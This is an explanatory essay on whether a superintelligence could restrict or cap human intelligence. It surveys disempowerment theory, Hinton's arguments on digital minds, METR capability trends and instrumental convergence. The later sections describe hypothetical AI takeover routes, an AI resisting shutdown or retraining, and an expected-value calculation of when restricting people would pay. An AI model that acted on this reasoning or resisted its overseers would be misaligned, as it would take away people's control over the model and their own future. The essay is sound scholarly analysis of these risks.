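# Could a superintelligent AI curtail human intelligence? The arguments and the conflicts of value behind them

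## What would it mean for a superintelligence to curtail human intelligence?

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every kind of thinking that matters, including science, strategy, persuasion and governing. The most discussed fear is that it would kill everyone. A broader fear is that people would survive, perhaps in comfort, while it decided what they may learn, build or become. Curtailing human intelligence, in this broad sense, means causing a lasting reduction in what human minds can know, decide, build or become.

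Leading researchers disagree about how seriously to take the danger, including the three who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio regard it as real, and Hinton thinks digital minds have advantages that biological ones lack. Yann LeCun has called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous", as the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024).

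### Goals, alignment and control

The statistician Irving John Good gave an early definition of superintelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). His "ultraintelligent machine" could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In *If We Succeed* (2022), the computer scientist Stuart Russell warns that machine abilities arrive unevenly. A search engine has an excellent memory but cannot plan, and the reverse is true of a chess program. He therefore does not expect AI to overtake human intelligence at a single moment. The capability gap, meaning how far the most capable AI exceeds people (including people using other tools), can be huge in one field while people still lead in another.

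People who argue about what a superintelligence would do usually treat it as an agent, which Russell defines as anything that perceives and acts. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final one. For a chess program, checkmate is a final goal and capturing a rook can be an instrumental one. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals might share instrumental goals such as survival, resources and power.

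Saying that a machine "wants" something does not imply that it has feelings. Some philosophers still object that nothing can have goals unless it "gives a damn", and that this requires a body and a place in a social world. Bales gives the objection some weight but doubts that it is decisive, because future systems might meet the condition, and goal-seeking that falls short of it may be enough to cause trouble.

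Alignment means making an AI's aims and conduct fit what people intend or value. The usual example of failure is King Midas, who got exactly the golden touch he asked for and then could not eat. The Cambridge philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold use this story and add that humans treat each other and other animals badly, so a machine that faithfully copied human conduct would be dangerous. An AI might also fit someone's intentions without fitting what people value, for example by perfectly carrying out what a dictator intends.

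Disempowerment is humanity's loss of the power to shape its own future, whether or not anyone dies. One route is takeover, in which AI systems seize decisive control against human wishes, but there are quieter ones. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues complain that writers on "loss of control" mostly mean control of the AI, and seldom explain what control is (*Reframing AI Loss of Control*, 2026). They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In their example, a farmer who cannot cook stays hungry after a great harvest. By this definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it, and systems far short of superintelligence can cause this. The definition is very wide, and Chin and colleagues accept that such losses have long been possible, so it matters a great deal who loses control and over what.

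### Power over others and power to do things

Bales bases his account of disempowerment on the difference between power over people, such as a ruler has over subjects, and power to do things, such as a carpenter's power to make a table. Power over someone is, roughly, the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not. Power to do things is the capacity for a broad range of actions. Bales is most interested in one part of it, the capacity to build a flourishing life.

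Given this distinction, AI could gain power without people losing it. Nobody can dominate without someone else being dominated, but the power to do things can grow without anyone losing out. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, may grow rich and influential while the patients gain too. The standard reasons for expecting AI systems to seek power concern this second kind, which looks harmless, so an argument that people will lose power needs another step. Perhaps the systems would use their abilities to gain power over people, or take land, energy or money that people needed.

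Suppose AI systems come to run the banks, the ministries and the armies. They pay people well for work that is still useful to them, and bar everyone from a few technologies that might threaten the systems, much as governments already keep some technologies out of private hands. No election or strike can change these bans. People in this world have lost their power over the institutions that govern them and over the machines, but they have kept most of their power to do things. A schoolteacher, for example, can still marry, change jobs, raise children and learn the cello. Bales discusses both the wages and the bans, and concludes that AI power over people does not immediately imply a substantial loss of the capacity to live well.

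Whether the teacher has a complaint depends on one's theory of domination. According to the philosopher Philip Pettit, anyone subject to another's unchecked power to interfere is dominated, even if that power is never used. On another view, which Bales takes from the political theorist Amy Allen, domination depends on whether the arrangement works to people's disadvantage, so the teacher may have no complaint.

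Bales has two more terms for what people might lose. Incapacitation is the loss of the power to make a decent daily life, with food, shelter, friends and some meaning in it. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over where civilisation goes. People could be disenfranchised without being incapacitated. In one of his scenarios, humans keep most of Earth's resources and run a flourishing society, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation in which no human has a say. Bales leaves it partly open whether this counts as disempowerment.

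Bales argues that how bad things get depends largely on the scope of an AI's goals. A stock-trading system that aims to make as much money as possible, with no end date, would have reason to treat even slight human interference as a setback. A system that aims only to advise on one trade within the next minute would have no such reason. Whether an AI has reason to rule people also depends on its capability. One that is too weak cannot rule them, and one that is strong enough may have nothing to gain from their labour or fear from their anger, so ruling them makes sense only in a "Goldilocks zone" between the two. An AI beyond that zone might still take all the resources people need to live. Bales thinks the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if one grants very ambitious assumptions about future AI, but that the arguments for those assumptions remain speculative.

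### Four forms of curtailment

Bales's classification of losses of power needs slight changes to cover human intelligence, because people can lose mental abilities while keeping all their legal rights, and their mental development can be limited without any loss of the abilities they already have.

The simplest way a superintelligence could curtail human intelligence is by killing people, and it could do this without attacking them. An AI that seeks unlimited resources might cover farmland with solar panels and data centres, and people would starve. Bales quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's extreme version of the point, that the AI could use the atoms in human bodies for something else.

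Restriction leaves people alive but limits what they may know or build. For example, an AI that controls the world's computing centres might forbid all human research on rival AI systems and delete the existing papers. People could still study stars or make medicines, but one branch of knowledge would be closed to them for ever. The severity of a restriction depends on how many branches it closes and who can reopen them.

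A ceiling on human intelligence is easier to miss than a loss of existing abilities. An AI could cure every disease and give each child a superb education, yet refuse to allow any implant or genetic change that would bring a human mind near its own level. People would keep their skills and books and be better off than today in almost every respect, but their descendants would never come to understand things that are beyond any human today.

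Human intelligence could decline through disuse, without any prohibition on using it. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article on an early robot, that doctors were beginning to rely on computer diagnosis. AI experts told him that economic planners would gradually hand over near-complete control to computers, and scientists expected diplomats to do the same with their judgement. Suppose that after two generations of computer diagnosis, doctors no longer make their own diagnoses because the machine's are better, and medical schools no longer teach the skill. Each step was voluntary and most saved lives, but nobody is left who can check a diagnosis that looks odd.

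### The values that could lead there

An AI might hold people back in pursuit of aims that have nothing to do with them. Russell stresses that such aims need not arise from machine consciousness. People would have created them by giving a highly competent system a fixed objective that left out something they cared about. If humans might then switch the system off or build a competitor, its objective gives it a reason to stop them. The system would act against people because they were in its way, even if it felt no hatred.

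An indifferent AI would harm people as a side effect of a plan in which they play no part, even as opponents. Bales borrows an observation from the sociologist Heinrich Popitz that whoever plants trees or poisons forests decides what later generations will have to live with. A very capable AI could similarly remake the conditions of human life while pursuing an unrelated goal.

Even a benevolent superintelligence could curtail people's choices, and where it did so for their own good, this would be paternalism. Price and Vold argue that safety requires machines to be ethically as well as cognitively superhuman, and then ask what it would be like to live under them. Such machines might take away the freedom to favour one's own tribe. Price and Vold do not assume that this would be a loss, since ending the freedom to keep slaves was progress. But they worry about "sanctimonious silicon curtailing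 our options" so skilfully that people never notice the limits, and about life in "a well-curated moral zoo". Their example is an AI that allocates a health service's resources more fairly than humans can, and in doing so takes away some of the discretion of senior doctors.

An AI could also obey its owners perfectly while they used it to seize power over everyone else, a possibility Bales mentions before turning to takeover by AI systems themselves. The AI would be aligned with its owners, but the rest of humanity might find the result hard to distinguish from conquest by a machine.

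The last value is successionism, the view that AI should, or may rightly, take humanity's place. An AI might hold this view, as might the people who build one. An early example was Ross Quillian, a computer-memory expert whom Darrach met. Quillian wanted people and machines to collaborate, but said that if he had to choose sides, his loyalties would go "to intelligent life, no matter in what medium it may arise".

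Only some of these values involve hostility. An AI guarding its own aims, or serving a faction, may treat most people as adversaries. An indifferent AI bears people no ill will, a benevolent one means well, and a successionist one may want people to live long and pleasant lives after AI succeeds them. The same value can also lead to different forms of curtailment. A benevolent AI could restrict human intelligence, cap it or let it decline slowly through disuse, depending on what it believed was good for people.

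### From Butler to the gorilla problem

Most of these possibilities are older than the computer. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution, recounts that the English writer Samuel Butler read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after arriving in New Zealand. In June 1863 he sent a Christchurch newspaper a half-joking letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, under the name Cellarius. The letter suggested that people are building their own successors, and that the successors' rule might be kind. Man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably be better off for it. Butler proposed destroying every machine at once, and wrote that if this was already impossible, human servitude had begun.

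Alan Turing applied the idea to computers in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme in Manchester. He added that machines would probably outstrip human powers soon after they began to think, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits on each other. He concluded that at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control", and cited Butler's novel *Erewhon* as an illustration.

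Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual activities could design even better machines, since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers have worked on that condition ever since. Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building the machine early. He measured its value in "megakeynes", a unit equal to a million times the value to the world of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but admitted he was unsure whether that value would be positive or negative, because the human race might become redundant.

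Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research, told Darrach that once computers had control, people might never get it back, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." He thought the computers would be hard to switch off, because turning off a system that runs a country's economy would be like cutting off the country's food supply. According to Darrach, Minsky also predicted a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years, which was wrong by decades.

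Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) added a precedent, which he calls the gorilla problem. The ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow" (quoted in the Cato Institute's review of the book). Humans did not set out to defeat gorillas, and many people are fond of them, but humans still largely decide what happens to them. Russell asks whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines much more intelligent than they are. The comparison is imperfect in one important way, because people design their machines, whereas gorillas had no say in what humans would want. Russell proposes that people design machines whose only purpose is to satisfy human preferences. Because these machines would be unsure what those preferences are, they would have a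 reason to let people switch them off.

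## Why might digital minds outgrow and overpower biological ones?

The gorilla comparison holds only if machines become much more intelligent than people. Hinton long thought computer models were weaker than the brain, but he had changed his mind by the time he left Google in 2023. His argument depends more on how digital and biological minds preserve and share knowledge than on how clever any one chatbot is.

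### Knowledge that outlives its hardware

Today's chatbots run on neural networks, programs in which simple units pass numbers to each other along connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training adjusts the weights, which store everything the network has learned. Digital computers that follow the same instructions on the same numbers get the same result, so an engineer can copy the weights to a new machine and run exactly the same model there. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) calls such a model immortal. If a fire destroys the data centre, what the model learned survives as long as a copy of the weights exists somewhere else.

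Nobody can move a brain's knowledge this way, because the strengths of its connections work only with the quirks of that brain's own neurons. Hinton calls this kind of computation mortal, since the knowledge dies with the hardware. A teacher can pass some of it on first, but only by saying and doing things that a student learns to imitate, a process Hinton describes as "slow and painful".

Exact copies can also learn in many places at once. Suppose a thousand copies of one model each read a different library. After every batch of text, each copy works out how it would change each weight so as to predict that text better. The computers then average the thousand proposed changes and apply the average to every copy. If w stands for the weights and Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on for the changes that n copies propose, the update is:

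new w = w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

Copies of a digital model remain identical, and each one gains from text that only the others have read. Hinton told a conference in May 2023 that once one model learns something, "all the others know it", according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. By contrast, a physicist who wants a friend to know quantum mechanics has to teach it.

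According to TeamDay's *Geoffrey Hinton*, which summarises one of Hinton's talks, a sentence carries about 100 bits of information, while copies of a digital model can share trillions. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. In an interview with the journalist Scott Pelley, which Digital Scholarship reproduces, Hinton said that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion. If copies of such a chatbot exchanged one bit per connection, they would share as much information as ten billion sentences. A person who spoke a sentence every five seconds, without sleeping, would need about 1,600 years to say them all, while a network link that carries 100 billion bits a second would need ten seconds to send the same information.

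A chatbot has a hundredth of the brain's connections yet knows far more than any person. This also suggests to Hinton that it has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

### Does faster sharing mean better learning?

The bandwidth comparison exaggerates the machine's lead, because a bit of weight change does not amount to a bit of knowledge. Copies that read similar books propose similar changes, so averaging them mostly removes noise. Doubling the copies doubles the reading but may teach the model little that is new. Human sentences, meanwhile, convey more than their hundred bits suggest, because the listener already knows so much. For example, a surgeon who hears that a patient is allergic to penicillin may revise the whole treatment plan.

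Averaging also works only while the copies' weights stay similar. Two networks that train apart for a long time can store the same fact in quite different weights, and their average may be worse than either network. Averaging also shares only what the copies have stored in their weights. If a model runs with fixed weights and one copy solves a hard problem in a conversation, no other copy learns the solution until the developer trains on it or passes it along as text, which is roughly how people share solutions.

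Hinton's inference about connections is weaker still. A large chatbot is trained on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes, while a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction as many words. The chatbot may therefore store more facts because it was trained on more text, and its way of learning could be worse than the child's.

That way of learning is backpropagation. The computer compares the network's output with the right answer, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. According to Hinton, it scales much better than any procedure yet found for analogue hardware. The brain probably learns differently. Backpropagation has to store each layer's activity and then run back through the layers using weights that mirror the forward ones. *Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Without Backpropagation* (2025) notes that researchers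 find this hard to reconcile with what they know of the brain's circuits. They have built alternatives such as the Forward-Forward method, which Hinton proposed in 2022. In this method, each layer learns separately to give real data a high score and corrupted data a low one, where the score is the sum of the squares of its units' activity. Even if the brain can't run backpropagation, its own method need not be worse, because evolution may have found a procedure that engineers have not.

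Much of Hinton's conclusion holds despite these objections. Digital computers can copy a model exactly, restore it after hardware fails and pool what its copies learn, whether or not backpropagation learns better than the brain does. An inefficient learner with ten thousand lifetimes of experience can still end up knowing more than an efficient learner with one. In Brown's report, Hinton gives the example of a doctor who has seen 100 million patients and so notices trends that a doctor with a thousand patients would miss. This advantage is largest where there are many examples to learn from, as with medical scans and computer code. It is smaller for decisions such as whether a country should go to war, because far fewer records of them exist.

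Hinton thinks a shortage of data need not hold language models back. If a model reasons from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another, it has found an error without reading anything new, and it can train on that. He therefore expects language models to become "hugely smarter without a lot more data", as Fortune (2026) reported in June. However, a contradiction shows that something is wrong without showing which belief to give up. A proof can often resolve that question in mathematics, but usually not in politics.

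### Energy, speed and the size of a skull

Biology does have one large advantage, which is low power use. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains.

Part of the difference comes from analogue hardware. In an analogue circuit, a voltage can represent a unit's activity, and how easily a component conducts electricity can represent a weight. The current that flows is the product of the two, and currents that meet in a wire add up. A digital chip gets the same answer by switching a great many transistors fully on or off. Engineers could build analogue learning machines and let each network adapt to the flaws of its own chip, but they would lose the ability to make working copies. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) presents this as giving up a program that transfers naturally to millions of machines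 in exchange for substantial energy savings.

Digital minds are expensive to run, but a company can buy more electricity to power them, while a brain cannot use extra power. The adult skull holds well under two litres and does not grow. The brain has some 80 billion neurons, according to The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2025), and a person cannot add another 80 billion. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while chips switch billions of times. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at around 120 metres a second, and an optical cable carries them more than a million times faster. Unless people find ways to raise human intelligence directly, these limits will change only at the pace of evolution.

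Faster parts do not necessarily make a machine think a million times faster than a person. The brain makes up for slow parts by using billions of them at once, and a chatbot has to run its whole network for every fragment of a word. In practice, the lead has been much smaller. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, are typically several times faster than people on the software tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

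### Where the capability gap stands in late 2026

METR is a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, and its best-known measure rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. For each AI agent, the researchers fit a curve that gives the chance of success at every task length. The agent's time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50 per cent. An agent with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a job that would take a newly hired engineer two hours, though the agent itself might spend ten minutes on it.

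The horizon has grown very quickly. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher at METR, expected it to reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought this much too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) noted that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had managed about five hours and its successor, two and a half months later, about twelve, although the plausible range for the second figure was 5 to 66 hours. METR needed longer tasks, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published results from a new set in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which amounts to a tenfold increase every year.

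Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is more trustworthy than the individual numbers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, whereas a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for an AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

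A bigger problem is that most of METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. The models did badly on the tasks in the November set that called for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when the models were asked to design new tests for AI systems, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and that they graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on real jobs from its own office. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two in the title, which lead its index of general capability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI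 and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's.

The most important field is AI research itself, because Good's intelligence explosion begins there. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities and judged the results (OpenAI, *Research acceleration*, 2026). By November OpenAI's agents were completing 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but they failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

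Anthropic gave METR unusual access to study the same question. The company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 on an internal capability index, as EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports. METR's broader estimate was that the pace had doubled, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and it judged that AI's own research work probably explained most of the increase, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Outsiders have to take that judgement largely on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's investigators found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

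If the judgement is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works it out roughly as follows. Capability depends on computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Better methods in turn need both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Suppose the two matter equally, so that the rate of improvement varies with the square root of each:

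rate of improvement ∝ √(labour × experimental computing)

With experimental computing unchanged, labour must then increase by a factor of four to nine, the square of two to three. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra settles on a factor of about ten, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at a factor of about twelve.

Direct measurement has so far found smaller speed-ups, on a narrower question. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment covered only one task and did not test people working without AI.

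Cotra warns that the process could compound, since faster research produces better AI researchers. Naively extended, she writes, the trend implies superintelligence within a year. The extension assumes that each improvement brings the next one at least as quickly, even though experiments still need chips and good ideas get scarcer. It also assumes that the models' poor judgement about what is worth researching will improve along with their coding, or will not matter. At present, that judgement is the main limitation. A machine that does a week's programming in an afternoon makes its human supervisor much faster, but if it cannot tell a good research question from a bad one, progress still depends on how quickly the supervisor can choose the questions.

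### From intelligence to power

If digital minds nevertheless pull far ahead, Hinton thinks people could probably not stop a superintelligence that wanted control. According to Gardels, the editor of *Noema*, Hinton said in his Romanes Lecture at Oxford that history offers little evidence of lesser intelligences escaping domination by a superior one. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* starts from his challenge to podcast listeners to name a smarter thing that a dumber one controls.

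Physicists take orders from ministers, and brilliant engineers work for owners who could not follow their calculations. Hinton could fairly answer that these are small differences within one species, but they show that power also comes from law, money, numbers and force. The gorillas' case supports this too. A gorilla could easily overpower a lone human in a forest, but people came to dominate the planet because they could talk, cooperate and hand down tools and knowledge over thousands of generations. This weakens the sceptic's argument, however, because Hinton thinks digital copies are better than people at this kind of collective learning.

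Persuasion is the easiest route to imagine, because a system without a body could get people to act for it. Hinton told the 2023 conference that a model can learn manipulation from every novel and from Machiavelli, and that someone who can manipulate people can invade a building in Washington without going there. Technology is another route, because a system that designs better chips, medicines or weapons than anyone else has something to bargain with, and would be hard to switch off for the reason Minsky gave. Speed makes both routes more dangerous. Thousands of copies of a system could find and exploit a flaw in a bank's software before the people responsible had time to respond.

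Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think that this sort of reasoning leaves out most of the steps between more capable AI and its effects on society. They accept that advanced AI will transform society and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of the transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in AI. They use the term "technological determinism" for the belief that a superintelligence would simply overcome such obstacles, and they find this belief among the heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks.

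In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. Both inventions changed almost everything, but only because people also did work such as rewiring factories.

Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI research is close to running without people. In their tests, AI agents tried to conduct open-ended research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. They describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that a computer can check and its performance on everything else, which includes most of the work of governing or seizing a country.

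Kapoor and colleagues' argument is most convincing where AI needs permission. A hospital can decline to use a diagnostic system, and a regulator can make a drug company wait. The argument is less convincing for a system that breaks the rules, since a program that steals money or copies itself to other computers doesn't need anyone's approval. Besides delay, they want a broad set of defences, and they call resilience, society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, the most neglected of them. They also want to ease some bottlenecks, for instance by testing drugs faster, so that people get the benefits of AI sooner. Such reforms could save many lives, but any that remove human checks also remove some chances for a person to notice a problem and refuse.

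AI's physical dependence on people gives them more time than Hinton's starkest remarks imply. In 2023 he said that a digital intelligence might keep humans around for a while "to keep the power stations running", so even he accepted that it would need them at first. As long as people mine the metals, repair the grid and guard the data centres, they have leverage over any machine, however clever. They could lose that leverage in a few years, without being outwitted, if robots learn to do the same jobs or if owners hand over the work because machines are cheaper.

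Even if digital minds could take control, they might not have a reason to, and Hinton's statements suggest different answers on this point. In the 2023 abstract, he suggested that digital minds should be less prone to wars than people because they did not evolve. But in the Romanes Lecture, he expected them to start evolving as rival systems compete for computing power and the most aggressive ones win.

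## Why would an AI with aims of its own restrict people?

An AI could have a reason to seek control even if it isn't aggressive and didn't evolve among rivals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro illustrated this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) with a chess-playing robot. Its designers never tell it to protect itself, but it can't win a game while it is off. If it plans well and cares only about winning, it therefore has a reason to stop people from switching it off. It also has a reason to break into other machines, because extra computing power would help it win. Omohundro called such drives "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted" (quoted in Clark, *The Veto Variable*, 2026).

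The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave instrumental convergence its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that some instrumental goals are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. For example, if an AI wants as many paperclips as possible and its owners plan to retrain it to want none, it has a reason to prevent the retraining because that would lead to fewer paperclips. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (2021) treats everything on Bostrom's list as a form of power, which helps with objectives almost by definition.

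### Why people are in the way

In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) apply the idea to people. They imagine a superintelligence whose only goal is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, then an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. The machine would want resources that people depend on. It would realise that people object to losing them and might try to stop it.

People can switch an AI off or retrain it. Clark calls this power a veto and argues that it makes nearly any goal that takes time harder to achieve. Even people who aren't hostile to the AI might use the veto out of caution, mercy, boredom or fear. Because the AI can't fully predict when they will, it has to treat interruption as a constant risk.

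An AI may also want to control things it has no direct use for, because someone else could use them against it. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide and seek, in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for spotting them. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks, and the seekers learned to get in with a ramp. The hiders had no direct use for the ramps, but they then learned to lock them away before the seekers could reach them.

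The main threat people could pose to a superintelligence is their ability to build another one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction, makes this argument in *But why would the AI kill us?*. People who have just built one superintelligence can probably build a second. Even if people are no match for the first, the second could be, and it might want something quite different.

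An AI that feared only human weapons could confiscate them and leave the laboratories open, but one that feared people would build a rival AI would have to worry about what they know and what they might discover. It could begin by taking over the chip factories and large data centres. But better methods let people build the same AI with less computing power, so it would also have reason to stop research on those methods, and perhaps on the mathematics and brain science behind them. Nobody can say in advance which discovery will lead to a rival, so a cautious AI would ban many kinds of research. It might also ban implants or genetic changes that made people much cleverer, since cleverer people could build a rival sooner or become rivals themselves. An AI could therefore have a reason to restrict people and limit their intelligence even if it had no use for anything they own.

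Soares thinks that killing people would be easier than monitoring them all, because clever people would try to evade the monitoring. Commenters under the post disagreed about the resources needed. One estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use less than a trillionth of its resources to bring the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion. Another pointed out that running several AI police officers for every person would take few resources compared with keeping that person alive. These replies make killing look less likely but restriction more likely, since an AI has little reason to forgo a precaution that takes almost none of its resources.

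### When does restriction pay?

An AI with a reason to restrict people may still do better to leave them alone, because the attempt could fail. Suppose achieving its goal is worth 100 to it. If it leaves people free, someone might switch it off or build a rival, so it has a 90 per cent chance of success and an expected value of 90. Successfully restricting people would remove that danger but use up resources worth 2, leaving 98. If the attempt fails, which has probability q, people shut the AI down and it gets nothing. Restriction therefore has an expected value of 98 × (1 − q), which is more than 90 only if q is below about 8 per cent.

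More generally, if p is the chance of success with people free and c is the cost of restricting them, restriction pays only when:

q < 1 − 100p / (100 − c)

The table applies this formula to a few invented situations.

| Situation | Chance of success if people stay free | Cost of restriction | Restriction pays if the risk of failure is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 90% | 2 | 8% |
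| People trust the AI and seldom interfere | 99% | 2 | Never pays |
| People are close to building a rival | 50% | 2 | 49% |
| People plan to replace the AI soon | 10% | 2 | 90% |
| The AI is far abler, so restriction is cheap | 99% | 0.01 | 1% |

The capability gap matters mostly because it changes q. An AI about as clever as its guards might fail half the time. Restriction would then be worth 49 in the starting example, and the AI would do better to leave people alone. An AI with the same goal but far more capable than its guards might fail one time in a hundred, which would make restriction worth about 97.

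A gap in ability wide enough to put the AI beyond Bales's "Goldilocks zone" can also protect people. If they could spoil the AI's plans only once in 100,000 times, leaving them free would be worth 99.999 out of 100 to the AI, and restricting them would be worse even if it lowered the value of the outcome by only 0.01. But the AI may never be that safe from people as long as they can build a rival, because they then don't have to outwit the first superintelligence themselves.

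An AI's trust in people affects its choice by changing p. If it expects people to let it get on with its work, its expected payoff is 99 if it leaves them free and at most 98 if it restricts them, so it has no reason to take the risk. An AI that expects people to scrap it within the year would accept a risk of failure of almost 90 per cent, much as a prisoner facing execution might attempt an escape that will probably fail. Promising to let AI systems continue their work could therefore make people safer, if the systems had reason to believe the promise.

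The AI may also care about people's freedom. In the starting example, if restricting people made the outcome 8 points worse by the AI's own values, restriction would never be its better choice, however sure it was of success. If a rival were on the way, the loss would have to be six times as large to rule out restriction.

### What do the power-seeking theorems prove?

Whether an AI would care that much depends on what goals it ends up with. Some researchers have tried to show mathematically that most goals favour power. The AI researcher Alexander Turner and four colleagues published the best-known result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). As Thorstad explains in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), their model has an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. Every step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, a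 number between 0 and 1. The agent's power in a state s is, roughly, how well it could do from there on average across many possible sets of rewards:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the value of the best plan from s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which Turner and colleagues subtract because power concerns the future. The fraction at the front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

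The theorems work by counting. For example, suppose a patient agent can either switch itself off or stay on and settle in one of two rooms. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three end states in six orders. The off state gets the 3 in two of them, so staying on is best in the other four. With 99 rooms, the off state would get the highest reward in only one of every hundred orders.

Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this argument. Suppose state A offers all the options of state B, allowing for a relabelling of states. Then at least as many rearrangements of the rewards make A the more powerful state as make B the more powerful. Under similar conditions, moving to the state with more options also tends to be the best choice. Shutdown leaves an agent with only one option, so the best plan avoids it under most rearrangements.

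This result is sound for ideal planners in a simple kind of world. Turner and colleagues also conjectured that such agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense, but Thorstad points out that they gave little argument for this. An agent might keep its options open to benefit humanity or save the whales. A tendency to resist shutdown would make a hostile AI hard to stop, but it is no reason to expect an AI to be hostile.

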